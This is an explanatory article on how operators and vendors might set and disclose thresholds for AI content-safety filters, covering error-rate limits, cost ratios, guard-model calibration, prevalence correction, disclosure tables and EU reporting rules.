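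BERT's false positive rate on the SpamAssassin emails was 1.1% with reference emails from the same collection and 2.1% with reference emails from Enron. GPT-4o's rate on the Enron emails rose from 0.1% to 1.7% when the reference emails came from SpamAssassin, probably because the threshold dropped to the next of GPT-4o's ten scores. Claude's rate stayed within the target in both directions.

These failures are modest given how different the collections are, and the theory limits how large they can get. If a small share ε of harmless traffic has changed, the false positive rate is at most α + ε. For example, if scam messages that customers paste into a bank's chat make up a new 2% of its harmless messages, a filter with a 1% target could wrongly block up to about 3% of harmless messages. But the operator needs to know ε to use this limit, and usually finds it out afterwards.

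The reference set can also be unrepresentative from the start. It is easy to build one from messages that the filter let through and nobody complained about, but this leaves out the harmless messages with high scores. The threshold is then set too low, and the filter blocks more harmless messages than the operator asked for, even though its recorded error rate meets the target.

An overall limit on the error rate can be exceeded within some groups of users, so an operator that wants the limit to hold in every language has to test each language separately.

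### Why a limit on misses is harder

An operator could instead require the filter to miss no more than 5% of harmful messages while blocking as few harmless ones as possible. The mathematics is the same with the two classes swapped, but the data is much harder to get.

To show with 95% confidence that a filter misses fewer than 5% of harmful messages, an operator needs at least 59 harmful examples, and the filter must catch them all. For a miss rate below 1%, it needs 299. Harmful messages are rare, so finding that many takes a lot of searching. If 1% of traffic is harmful, the operator would have to search about 5,900 random messages to find 59 and about 29,900 to find 299. If only 0.1% is harmful, these figures are ten times higher. Because samples of this size allow no misses, one oddly worded threat with a very low score would force the threshold below that score, and the filter might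 then block a large part of the harmless traffic.

Tong and colleagues met this problem in data on state-led mass killings, where missing a killing is worse than raising a false alarm. Only 60 of the 6,365 records preceded a killing, and their method reserves half of those 60 for setting the threshold. With 30 cases, the lowest miss rate anyone could demonstrate at 90% confidence is about 7.4%. They suggested limiting the miss rate to 20%, for users willing to accept false alarms on up to 40% of the other records.

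An operator can't get around this by collecting the harmful messages that its filter has already flagged. That set would leave out the harmful messages the filter missed, so the measured miss rate would be near zero. User reports are a better source, but they leave out harmful messages that users enjoyed.

Disputed labels do more damage too. Suppose annotators check all 100,000 messages in the example and mistake 1% of the harmless ones for harmful. That puts 990 harmless messages in the same pile as the 1,000 harmful ones. The middle setting correctly lets nearly all of the 990 through, but they count as misses, and its measured miss rate jumps from 20% to about 59%. The opposite mistake matters much less. If annotators mistook 10% of the harmful messages for harmless, the measured false positive rate would rise only from 1% to about 1.1%. (Both figures assume that the mistakes fall at random.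 Real annotators disagree most about borderline messages, which would soften the first effect.)

Someone asking for help with homework has no reason to study the threshold, but someone whose threat was blocked will reword it. If the middle setting misses 20% of attempts, and attempts are independent, a user who tries five times has a 67% chance of getting through. The new wordings also stop resembling the old ones, so exchangeability fails for the messages the filter is meant to catch. Bista and colleagues note that disguising harmful messages changes how many the filter catches but not the false positive rate, unless attackers manage to plant their messages in the reference set.

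A vendor could still promise to catch 95% of a named collection of harmful messages. That promise would be useful, but it would apply only to that collection.

### When no threshold meets both limits

Many operators would like to limit both errors. In the 100,000-message example, none of the three settings keeps false positives to 1% and misses to 5%, and adding settings wouldn't help. Any threshold lower than the middle setting's would push false positives above 1%, and any higher threshold would miss more than the 20% missed at the middle setting.

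A system that accepts target error rates must be able to reject them when it can't find a threshold that meets them. The method in *Learn then Test* does this by returning no setting if no threshold passes its tests. With two limits, a threshold must pass a test for each.

The refusal should come with a reason, because the remedy depends on it. If the classifier isn't good enough, the operator needs a better one or has to relax a limit. If the reference set is too small to show that a good threshold works, the operator needs more labels. In the example, a useful reply would be that keeping false positives to 1% means missing 200 harmful messages a day, and keeping misses to 5% means wrongly blocking 4,950 harmless ones. The operator can then decide which limit to relax.

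The filter could also leave some messages undecided. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) shows how to control both error rates this way. The example filter could block everything above the middle threshold, allow everything below the strict one, and send the messages in between to people. People would receive 4,110 messages a day, 150 of them harmful. The filter would wrongly block 990 harmless messages and let 50 harmful ones through, as requested.

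The paper measures each error rate only among the messages that the filter decides. By that measure, the example slightly exceeds both limits, with error rates of 1.04% and 5.9%. The operator would need to widen the gap a little to meet them. It would also need enough staff to read more than 4,000 messages a day, which rules out this approach for most recipe apps.

### How face recognition does it

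Makers of fingerprint and face recognition systems have set thresholds by error rate for years. A face recognition system scores the similarity of two photos and declares a match if the score reaches the threshold. The false match rate is the share of photo pairs showing different people that the system wrongly matches, and the false non-match rate is the share of pairs showing the same person that it wrongly rejects. *Face Recognition*, a set of slides from the US standards agency NIST (Grother, 2026), says that the system's owner sets the threshold "to implement a policy", which is expressed as a false match rate.

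NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set error limits for systems that check who is logging in. The false match rate must be 1 in 10,000 or better for all demographic groups, and the false non-match rate should be below 5%. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*, NIST previously allowed 1 false match in 1,000 and tightened the limit as the technology improved.

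The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, certifies products at several levels. The levels are named options, much like "low" and "high", but its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) attach error rates to each. These are the limits in laboratory tests for the lowest and highest levels.

| Level | People tested | Strangers accepted | Right person rejected | Fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
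| Level 1 | 25 | Under 1% | Under 7% | At most 15% |
| Level 2+ | 245 | Under 0.01% | Under 5% | At most 7% |

The vendor chooses the threshold but can't change it during the test. For both accepting strangers and rejecting genuine users, the upper end of an 80% confidence interval around the measured rate has to be under the limit, so FIDO expects vendors to aim well below the limits.

The last column comes from a separate test. The rate for strangers covers only people who make no effort to look like anyone else, and NIST warns that such a rate doesn't account for active impersonation. FIDO's laboratories therefore also test masks, photos and other fakes, with a maximum acceptance rate for each type. At Level 2+, a product can accept a fake 700 times as often as it accepts a stranger and still pass. A safety filter's miss rate on ordinary harmful messages is probably just as poor a guide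 to its miss rate on messages designed to get through.

Even a well-measured overall rate can hide large differences between groups. In its continuing evaluation of face recognition, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000, and then compares the rates by age, sex and region of birth (*FRTE Demographics*).

Grother reports results for one algorithm on men aged 20 to 35. At the same threshold, it wrongly matched about 1 pair in 24,000 when both men were born in Poland and about 1 in 1,550 when both were born in Ghana, a rate 15 times as high. NIST says such gaps occur even with good photos, and that one possible cause is too few faces from a group in the training data.

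The guidelines apply the limit to every group and require one fixed threshold, since NIST considers it infeasible to change the threshold for each demographic. The group with the most false matches then determines the threshold for everyone, so everyone gets more false rejections. FIDO offers an optional test of false rejections, in which the rate must be below 6% for each age, gender and skin tone group.

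These standards set their tightest limit on letting in the wrong person, which corresponds to a miss in a safety filter. Safety filters have the most trouble with misses. Face recognition has less trouble with this error because its test data is plentiful and beyond dispute. With 245 volunteers, there are nearly 30,000 pairs of different people, and no annotator has to decide whether a pair is borderline.

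## Could an operator state what each error costs?

Suppose an operator says that letting one harmful message through is as bad as blocking 19 harmless ones. This cost ratio of 19 is enough to set a threshold if the filter's scores are calibrated probabilities. The operator doesn't have to say how many errors it will tolerate, because the ratio, the classifier and the traffic determine that number.

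### From a ratio to a threshold

Count all costs in wrongful blocks, so that a false positive costs 1 and a miss costs *r*. If a message has probability *p* of being harmful, allowing it costs *pr* on average and blocking it costs 1 − *p*. Blocking costs no more than allowing when *pr* ≥ 1 − *p*, which rearranges to

*p* ≥ 1 / (1 + *r*).

A ratio of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a ratio of 4 gives 20%, and a ratio of 19 gives 5%.

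*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a more general version, in which correct decisions can also have costs. The threshold still depends on a single ratio: how much worse it is to allow a harmful message than to block it, divided by how much worse it is to block a harmless message than to allow it. On a crisis line, correctly blocking a question about suicide methods still leaves the caller without help, so the ratio is lower than it would be if correct blocks had no cost.

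The rule often acts against the more likely answer. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate. With a ratio of 19, a filter blocks a message that is 94% likely to be harmless. An operator that states a ratio of 19 is asking for this, perhaps without realizing it.

### Break-even ratios

The least damaging setting in the 100,000-message example depends on the ratio. This table gives the total daily damage from each setting's errors, measured in wrongful blocks, when 1% of the traffic is harmful.

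| Cost ratio | Lenient | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 899 | 1,390 | 5,050 |
| 10 | 4,099 | 2,990 | 5,450 |
| 50 | 20,099 | 10,990 | 7,450 |

Moving from lenient to middle stops 200 more harmful messages and blocks 891 more harmless ones, so it breaks even at a ratio of about 4.5. Moving from middle to strict breaks even at about 26. Among the three settings, lenient is therefore best below 4.5, middle between 4.5 and 26, and strict above 26. Below about 0.17, an operator would do better to turn the filter off, and above about 1,900, to block every message.

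When only 0.1% of the traffic is harmful, the stricter settings have less harm to stop, and the two boundaries rise to about 45 and 266. An operator with a ratio of 19 should then switch from the middle setting to the lenient one, even though the operator's values haven't changed.

### When some misses are worse than others

A single ratio assigns every miss the same cost, but the rule also works when the cost varies by message. In Elkan's bank example, refusing a payment gains $20 if it is fraudulent and loses $20 if it is legitimate. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is at least about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is at least about 4%.

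A safety filter could treat severity the way the bank treats the size of a payment. Suppose an operator considers a missed insult half as bad as a wrongful block, and a missed request for a fatal dose 200 times as bad. The filter would then block a message if the chance that it is an insult is above 67%, or if the chance that it is a request for a fatal dose is above 0.5%. It would allow a message with a 60% chance of being an insult, but block a question about painkillers with a 1% chance of coming from someone planning suicide.

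That second decision would turn away 99 worried parents and novelists for each person at risk. If one of those parents is asking because a child has swallowed the pills, wrongly blocking the message does far more harm than wrongly blocking a recipe question. So the harm assigned to a false positive has to vary with the message too.

Google's probability and severity scores are roughly the two inputs this rule needs, but a severity of 0.8 isn't necessarily twice as bad as one of 0.4. The operator would have to assign its own cost to each severity level.

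### Sending a message to a person

The same reasoning applies to a third action, human review. Suppose the operator considers one review as bad as *h* wrongful blocks, and the reviewer is always right. The filter should then allow a message when *p* is below *h*/*r*, block it when *p* is above 1 − *h*, and otherwise send it to a reviewer. If *r* is 19 and *h* is 0.2, the filter would allow messages below about 1%, block those above 80%, and send the rest to reviewers.

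Each day, 4,110 messages fall between the middle and strict thresholds, and 150 of them are harmful. At the same ratio, having people review these messages is worthwhile if the operator considers one review less than about 0.69 times as bad as one wrongful block.

Review also helps more with some classifiers than others. Hu simulated sending a reviewer the half of the items on which each model was least confident. On the other half, Gemma-2-9B had an error rate of 8.4%, down from 17.3% on all items. OLMo-2-7B, which made many of its mistakes with high confidence, had an error rate of 24.7% on the other half.

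A second automated check may add less. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) compared a filter that checks only the prompt with one that also reviews the model's response in selected cases. When both refused the same share of harmless requests, the extra review helped a little on one dataset but not consistently on another.

### Comparing filters without an exact ratio

Doctors face the same trade-off when they decide whom to send for a biopsy. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. This doctor's threshold is a 10% risk, which means the doctor considers missing a cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

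Their measure, net benefit, converts false positives into the same unit as correct detections and subtracts them. For a safety filter,

net benefit = (harmful messages caught − harmless messages blocked / *r*) / all messages.

Per 100,000 messages, the middle setting catches 800 harmful messages and blocks 990 harmless ones. At a ratio of 10, its net benefit is 800 − 990/10 = 701, so it is as useful as a filter that catches 701 harmful messages and never blocks a harmless one. The strict setting scores 455 and the lenient one 590, so the three settings rank in the same order as in the cost table.

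A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, each of which corresponds to a ratio. An operator that can only place its ratio between 10 and 20 can look for a filter that is best over that whole range. For example, *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* limits its main comparison to thresholds from 5% to 30%, or ratios from 19 down to about 2.3.

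Decision curves also include the options of treating everyone and treating no one, which are easy to forget. Hu compares the cost of using different models as moderators and finds that OLMo-2-7B is preferable when no more than 5% of the content is harmful. But by Hu's own error rates, there is no ratio or prevalence at which OLMo is the best choice. Wherever it costs less than the strongest open model, Qwen2.5-32B, having no filter costs less still. With 1% harmful content, having no filter is cheaper than either model up to a ratio of about 20, and Qwen is the cheapest of the three above that. (Hu's test items are harder than everyday messages, so on real traffic both models would probably be worth using at lower ratios.)

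Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show how to average a filter's cost over a limited range of ratios to get a single number for comparing filters, in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. They also note that choosing a classifier by accuracy amounts to assuming a ratio of 1. They reviewed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences.

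### Are guard models' scores probabilities?

The rule fails if a score of 0.05 doesn't mean a 5% chance of harm. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on twelve benchmarks. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. The lowest average error was 14.4% on prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% on responses (MD-Judge). Most of the models were overconfident, and many of their scores implied over 90% certainty.

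Calibration was often worse on prompts written to get past safety measures. WildGuard classified these prompts well, with an F1 score of 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%, so an operator couldn't have used its scores as probabilities.

Temperature scaling only partly fixed this. It cut Llama Guard's average error on responses from 22.7% to 19.4%, left Llama Guard 3's error on prompts at 16.1%, and raised MD-Judge's from 11.4% to 14.5%. Hu got much larger improvements from the same method, probably in part because Hu chose each temperature using items from the same benchmarks as the test, while Liu and colleagues chose theirs on one benchmark and applied it to the others. An operator that uses a temperature chosen on a vendor's test data is closer to Liu and colleagues' situation.

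Newer guard models aren't clearly better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports calibration errors, averaged over seven datasets, of 9.5% for Llama Guard 3, 12.7% for its successor Llama Guard 4, and 13.8% for Qwen3Guard 8B. The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest average, 8.75%. Errors varied widely between datasets, from 3% to 27% for Qwen3Guard and from 2% to 16% for LLaDA-Guard.

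Overconfident scores change the ratio that the filter actually applies. The best temperature for OLMo in Hu's test was 2.7. If that correction is right, a raw score of 0.05 means about a 25% chance of harm. An operator that stated a ratio of 19 and applied the 5% threshold to raw scores would in effect use a ratio of 3. To apply a ratio of 19, it would need a raw threshold of about 0.00035.

An operator can avoid probabilities by trying every threshold on a labelled set and keeping the one with the lowest total error cost. Google's *The What-If Tool* (2019) describes software that does this using a cost ratio the user enters, which defaults to 1. Elkan recommends a similar search for classifiers that rank items well but give poor probabilities. The labelled set must have the same share of harmful messages as the real traffic, or the operator must weight it to match.

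### Correcting for prevalence

Even calibrated scores need adjusting when the operator's traffic contains a different share of harmful messages from the vendor's test set. Elkan derives the correction, which is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (odds of harm in the new traffic / odds of harm in the old traffic).

Suppose the vendor calibrated its scores on a set of examples, half of which were harmful, and the operator's ratio is 19. The operator then wants to block anything with at least a 5% true probability of being harmful, but the score that corresponds to 5% depends on how much of the operator's traffic is harmful.

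| Share of traffic that is harmful | Threshold on the vendor's score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.32 |
| 1% | 0.84 |
| 0.1% | 0.98 |

If an operator with 1% harmful traffic ignored the correction and used a threshold of 0.05, it would block any message with a true probability of harm above about 0.05%. It would in effect be treating a missed harmful message as nearly 1,900 times as bad as a blocked harmless one.

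LLaDA-Guard's score is convenient here because it estimates how much better the label "unsafe" explains a text than "safe" does. Lek and colleagues turn the score into a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. An operator can replace that assumption with the proportion of unsafe texts in its own traffic, though they note that the true proportion is often unknown in practice.

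An operator can estimate prevalence by labelling a random sample, or from the share of messages its filter flags. In the example, the middle setting flags 1.79% of the traffic, which implies a prevalence of 1% if the false positive rate is 1% and the miss rate is 20%. But if the false positive rate is actually 1.2%, the prevalence is only about 0.75%. When harm is much rarer, an error of 0.25 percentage points can be larger than the estimate itself.

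The correction also assumes that only the mix of harmful and harmless messages has changed, not the kinds of message in each group. It can't help the bank whose customers start pasting scam messages into its chat.

### Can operators put a price on harm?

Many people would struggle to say whether a missed threat is 10 or 50 times as bad as a wrongful block. Medical researchers have the same trouble. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning during breast irradiation* describes the gains and losses behind net benefit as unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. Estimates vary even where the harm is financial. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) cites two estimates for bankruptcy prediction, where a miss means judging a failing company solvent. One put a miss at about 35 times as costly as a false alarm, and the other at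 10 to 50 times.

An operator's answer may also depend on how the question is worded. "At what probability would you block?" and "How many times worse is a miss?" are two ways to ask for the same ratio, but a manager could easily answer "50%" to the first and "ten times" to the second. Those answers imply ratios of 1 and 10, which require different settings in the example.

People with experience of cost calculations also make mistakes. Elkan criticises the costs published with a well-known German loan dataset, which charge a bank 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and nothing for a correct decision. Refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the two costs of refusing should be equal. The published costs instead count a missed profit of 1 as if it were money lost. This mistake doesn't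 change the threshold, since the bank should refuse at a one-in-six chance of default either way, but it gives the wrong total for the bank's losses.

In content moderation, a similar mistake does move the threshold. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) studies when a moderation system should pass a model's answer to a person. It bases the cost of a review on the reviewer's time and hourly pay, and sets it at about 0.64 of the cost of an error. Its formula adds the cost of an error the system lets through and also subtracts the cost of an error a reviewer catches, which counts the same loss twice. By that formula, the system should ask a person when the model's answer has more than a 32% chance of being wrong. Counting each error once raises this to 64%. For a yes-or-no decision, reversing an answer that doubtful would be cheaper than paying for a review, so human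 review would never be worthwhile at those prices. Bachar and colleagues report that changing the ratio of review cost to error cost doesn't affect which of their methods does best.

These are good reasons not to trust a stated ratio to the nearest whole number, but an operator rarely needs that precision. The middle setting is best for every ratio from 4.5 to 26, so an operator that says 10 when it means 20 still gets the right filter. The choice is less clear if the operator can only narrow the ratio to between 10 and 50. Compared with the best setting, the middle one would add harm equivalent to 3,540 wrongful blocks a day if the true ratio were 50, and the strict one would add the equivalent of 2,460 if it were 10.

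An operator can also reveal its ratio without stating it. Researchers call this metric elicitation, and *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) proposes showing people pairs of classifiers and asking which they prefer. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (2025) explains that pairs are used because people tend to answer inaccurately when asked for absolute preferences.

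Two questions are enough to set bounds on the ratio for the example filter. Would the operator rather miss 400 harmful messages a day and wrongly block 99 harmless ones, or miss 200 and block 990? Choosing the second implies a ratio above 4.5. Would it rather miss 200 and block 990, or miss 50 and block 4,950? Choosing the first implies a ratio below 26. A third question, comparing 200 and 990 with 100 and 2,490, would show whether the ratio is above or below 15. These are nearly the same choices as "lenient", "middle" and "strict", but the operator can see how many errors of each kind to expect.

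### Costs that fall on other people

An operator may honestly state what errors cost it but leave out the harm to other people. Bachar and colleagues, most of whom work for the company Zefr, price an error by the business the company would lose when customers leave. This makes sense for a company's budget, but it leaves out the target of a missed threat, unless that person is also a customer.

Suppose a missed piece of harassment harms an operator as much as 2 wrongful blocks, but does as much harm as 50 when everyone affected is counted. The operator would choose the lenient setting, while someone counting all the harm would choose the strict one, which lets through 350 fewer harmful messages a day.

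The bias can also run the other way. An operator that fears bad headlines may rate a miss as far more harmful than it is and give almost no weight to blocking a user. The harm then falls on the user, such as one who can't get an answer about contraception. *Never mind the metrics -- what about the uncertainty?* (2022) notes a similar problem in medicine, where a doctor and a patient may weigh the same diagnostic error differently.

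This gives vendors a reason to limit what operators can choose. Microsoft lets every customer change the severity thresholds, but according to its guide to the previous Foundry portal, customers need approval to turn a filter partly or fully off, or to have it label content without blocking it. Only "managed" customers could apply, and Microsoft wasn't accepting new managed customers. Google lets operators turn off its adjustable filters, but not its filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information.

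Each of these limits sets a minimum for how many times worse it is to miss some kind of harm than to block something harmless. It is hard to name an operator whose inconvenience could outweigh the harm of child sexual abuse material, so a filter that no one can adjust makes sense there. Neither company explains its limits this way, however, and legal duties and reputation probably matter too.

Microsoft requires approval for blocking too little but not for blocking too much, so the rule protects possible victims but not people whose harmless messages the filter blocks. A vendor could protect both groups by also setting a maximum false positive rate.

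The rules also limit what operators can measure. Most Microsoft customers can't run a harm filter in label-only mode to see what a setting would block. Google's cloud service restricts "block none", which still returns scores, but lets any operator choose "off", which returns no scores. An operator that wants to work out carefully how bad each error is may therefore find it easier to turn the filter off than to run it without blocking.

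### What happens when the filter or the traffic changes

A cost ratio and a target error rate can lead to the same setting now but different settings after the classifier improves. Suppose the vendor releases a new classifier that catches 80% of harmful messages on its lenient setting and 92% on its middle setting, with the same false positive rates as before. An operator with a 1% limit on false positives stays on the middle setting. Its misses fall from 200 a day to 80, and it still wrongly blocks 990 messages a day. An operator with a cost ratio of 5, which also used the middle setting before, now does best on the lenient one. It still misses 200 messages a day, but its wrongful blocks fall from 990 to 99.

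When an operator sets a fixed limit on false positives, any improvement in the filter goes entirely into catching more harm, even if the operator would rather have fewer false positives. Stating a cost ratio instead lets the improvement go wherever it benefits the operator most.

A change in prevalence also affects the two methods differently. A false positive limit of 1% selects the middle setting whether 1% or 0.1% of the traffic is harmful. That setting fits a cost ratio between 4.5 and 26 at 1% prevalence, and between 45 and 266 at 0.1%. If prevalence falls from 1% to 0.1% and an operator keeps the same limit, it is acting as if misses had become ten times worse relative to false positives.

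A limit on misses has the same effect. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) proposes designing filters around such a limit. In the example, a 5% limit on misses requires the strict setting. That setting makes sense only if the ratio is above 26 at 1% prevalence, or above 266 at 0.1% prevalence.

The argument for a fixed limit is that it protects harmless users from being blocked more often because of what other people do. Suppose attackers flood the service until 10% of its traffic is harmful. At a ratio of 19, the strict setting then gives the lowest weighted total of errors, and the share of harmless messages that the filter blocks rises from 1% to 5%, even though ordinary users haven't changed their behaviour. If the operator estimated prevalence separately for each language, the filter would also become stricter with everyone who wrote in the attackers'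 language.

An operator could state both a cost ratio to choose the threshold and a limit on false positives that overrides the ratio. With a ratio of 19 and a limit of 2%, the example filter would move to the lenient setting when traffic became cleaner and stay on the middle setting during the attack.

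## What would vendors and operators have to measure and publish?

An operator can't set a target error rate or apply a cost ratio unless someone has measured how often the filter is wrong. The large vendors publish few of the numbers an operator would need.

### What vendors publish now

OpenAI's June 2026 information sheet gives the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, but no error rates for the service's flags. The tests date from the model's release in September 2024 and cover only text, although six of the 13 categories also apply to images. OpenAI tests the model on production and public data, but the sheet gives results only for the public data and omits sample sizes.

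Microsoft's *Transparency Note* on Azure AI Content Safety, the service behind Foundry's filters, gives no error rates. Microsoft says performance depends on each customer's use and data, so "there's no universally applicable estimate of accuracy". It asks customers to label their own examples, measure both kinds of error and check whether the errors affect some groups more than others. Microsoft also warns about setting severity levels too low or too high but, like IBM in its advice on thresholds, gives no figures.

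Microsoft suggests starting with 50 examples per category as the first round of a repeated process. If a filter lets all 50 harmless messages through, its true false positive rate could still be almost 6%, or about 5,800 wrongful blocks a day in the example with 99,000 harmless messages.

Customers can also report errors. Microsoft advises them to first try another severity threshold, add a blocklist or define a custom category, and to send the details to its support team if the problem remains. Microsoft could learn a lot from these reports, but it couldn't calculate an error rate from them because they leave out the filter's correct decisions.

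AWS publishes a number but describes it in two ways. Its product page says that Guardrails helps customers block "up to 88%" of harmful text and images. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enhances generative AI application safety with new capabilities* gives 88% as the filter's accuracy. On a test set that is half harmful, a filter could be 88% accurate by catching 76% of the harmful content and blocking nothing harmless, or by catching 88% of the harmful content and wrongly blocking 12% of the rest. The second filter would make 11,880 wrongful blocks a day in the example. Neither description mentions a strength setting, and "up to" suggests a best case.

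Google doesn't even publish the cutoffs between its levels. Developers of open guard models tend to publish more, but they mostly report F1 scores instead of separate false positive and false negative rates.

### What a useful disclosure would contain

An operator needs the false positive rate and the miss rate at each setting. The vendor should give both rates separately for each harm category, language and classifier version, and for prompts and responses. For the hypothetical filter with three settings, the figures for violence in Portuguese prompts might look like this.

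| Setting | Harmless prompts blocked | False positive rate (95% interval) | Harmful prompts missed | Miss rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 3 of 3,000 | 0.1% (0.03–0.3%) | 120 of 300 | 40% (35–46%) |
| Middle | 30 of 3,000 | 1% (0.7–1.4%) | 60 of 300 | 20% (16–25%) |
| Strict | 150 of 3,000 | 5% (4.3–5.8%) | 15 of 300 | 5% (3–8%) |

The intervals show how far the true rates could plausibly be from the measured ones. An operator with a 1% limit on false positives can see that the middle setting might exceed it.

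The vendor would also have to describe where the test messages came from, who labelled them, how often the labellers agreed and what definition of harm they used. The most important detail is how the vendor found the harmful messages, since a set drawn from messages the filter had already flagged would leave out the ones it missed.

The harmless messages should include borderline ones, such as visitors' questions to a Holocaust museum. A vendor could add 300 of these for each category and report the results on a separate line.

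The vendor could also report the total number of harmless messages that at least one category's filter blocks, since an operator can't calculate it from the separate rates.

### How much labelling this takes

Microsoft's note lists English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese as languages its service supports. The service covers four main categories of harm. Foundry's filters check prompts and responses.

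| Items | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 3,000 × 8 languages × 2 (prompts and responses) | 48,000 |
| Harmful | 300 × 4 categories × 8 languages × 2 (prompts and responses) | 19,200 |

These are roughly the smallest samples that could show, at 95% confidence, a false positive rate below 0.1% and a miss rate below 1%, and they suffice only if the filter makes no errors on them. Extra settings don't require extra labels, because the vendor can score each item once and apply every threshold to the scores. A new version of the classifier doesn't require new labels either, until the messages go out of date. The borderline harmless messages would add another 19,200.

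At the FlexBench annotators' speeds, labelling all 67,200 items once would take about 2,700 hours by hand, or 750 hours if they corrected a language model's suggestions. Having three people label each item by hand would take about 8,100 hours, or roughly five years full-time for one person. That would be a serious expense for a small developer, but not for Microsoft or Amazon.

Finding the harmful messages could take longer than labelling them. Self-harm made up 0.09% of OpenAI's 2022 sample. At that rate, a vendor would have to read about 333,000 random messages in one language to find 300 examples. It would instead use other classifiers to find likely examples or pay native speakers to write some, but either method would miss some kinds of harm. Vendors already do similar work to train their models. OpenAI says it combines de-identified real data, expert labels and synthetic examples.

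The number of labels grows quickly with the number of languages. AWS says that the Standard tier of its filter supports up to 60 languages. Running the same test in all 60, with six categories, would take 360,000 harmless items and 216,000 harmful ones. AWS could start with the most widely used languages and mark the others "not measured". That would still tell operators more than a list of 60 supported languages.

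With eight languages and three settings, the finished table would have 192 rows and 384 error rates. About 19 of the 95% confidence intervals would miss the true rate by chance, so one odd result isn't a good reason for an operator to switch vendors.

### Who should measure what

It makes sense for the vendor to measure misses, because it can collect harmful messages once for all its customers. It can also test a new version before releasing it, which an operator often can't.

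Only the operator can measure what depends on its own traffic, such as prevalence, precision and the false positive rate among its users. Reading a few hundred blocked messages can be enough to estimate the false positive rate. In the 100,000-message example, the middle setting blocks 1,790 messages a day. Suppose the operator reads 400 of these at random and finds that 221 are harmless. It can then estimate that about 990 of the day's blocks were wrong, for a false positive rate of 1%, give or take about 0.1 percentage points. Reading 400 random messages from the whole day's traffic would turn up only about four wrongful blocks, too few for such a precise estimate.

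Blocked messages don't show what the filter missed, so the operator has to use the vendor's figures or label some of the messages that the filter let through, starting with those with the highest scores. The operator also needs permission to read its users' messages, which a bank or a crisis line may not have.

Operators could send their results to the vendor. If 50 operators each reported a false positive rate, the vendor could publish a separate range for each type of product, such as help desks, games and tutoring apps, without publishing anyone's messages. A new operator could then look up the range for the products most like its own. The developer of a recipe app could reasonably rely on those figures instead of taking its own measurements.

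### Could the words stay?

Vendors could publish all this and still offer "low", "medium" and "high", as long as each word came with a numerical range. Engineers have used named levels this way for decades. The international standard IEC 61508 assigns safety integrity levels to automatic safety systems. One such system might close a valve when the pressure gets too high. For systems that rarely have to act, each level is a range for the average probability that the system fails when needed.

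| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% |

The equivalent for a safety filter is the miss rate. The middle setting in the example misses 20% of harm, which is too unreliable for any level, while the strict setting's 5% would fall within level 1. (A filter wouldn't qualify on that number alone, because the standard also has rules for how engineers design and test a system.)

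Safety integrity levels limit only failures to act, not how often a plant shuts down for no reason, even though those shutdowns lose money. A safety filter's users also need protection from wrongful blocks, so a word such as "medium" has to come with information about both kinds of error.

Definitions are also easy to overlook. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. In a 2014 study covering 24 countries, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that readers took the IPCC's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Readers came closer to the official meanings when the numerical range appeared next to the word. A vendor should show the range in the settings menu, because many operators will not read the manual.

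A vendor can adjust only one threshold for each setting, so it usually can't keep both error rates within a fixed range in every language. It could define "medium" as blocking 0.5% to 2% of the harmless messages in its reference set, and publish the measured miss rate beside that definition. The middle setting in the Portuguese table would qualify, since its whole interval lies between 0.7% and 1.4%. If a new classifier moved a language's rate outside the range, the vendor would adjust that language's threshold.

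With a false-positive range of 0.5% to 2%, an operator can expect between 495 and 1,980 wrongful blocks a day. That is a wide range, but it is far more informative than the label "medium" is now. Publishing the miss rate is still essential, because a false-positive range alone would hide failures such as Qwen3Guard's with Arabic hate speech.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires online platforms and other services that carry users' content to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must break these indicators down by official EU language.

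The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) supplies the forms, which companies have had to use since July 2025. The forms have fields for accuracy, precision and recall (the share of harm caught). Companies must report each classifier separately and describe how they calculated the figures. The miss rate can be calculated from recall, but the false positive rate appears only in a list of optional indicators.

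These duties fall on the service that moderates its users' content, not on the vendor that supplied the classifier. Most small companies are exempt, and the forms have no field for a strength setting. So even full compliance wouldn't give an operator the table it needs.

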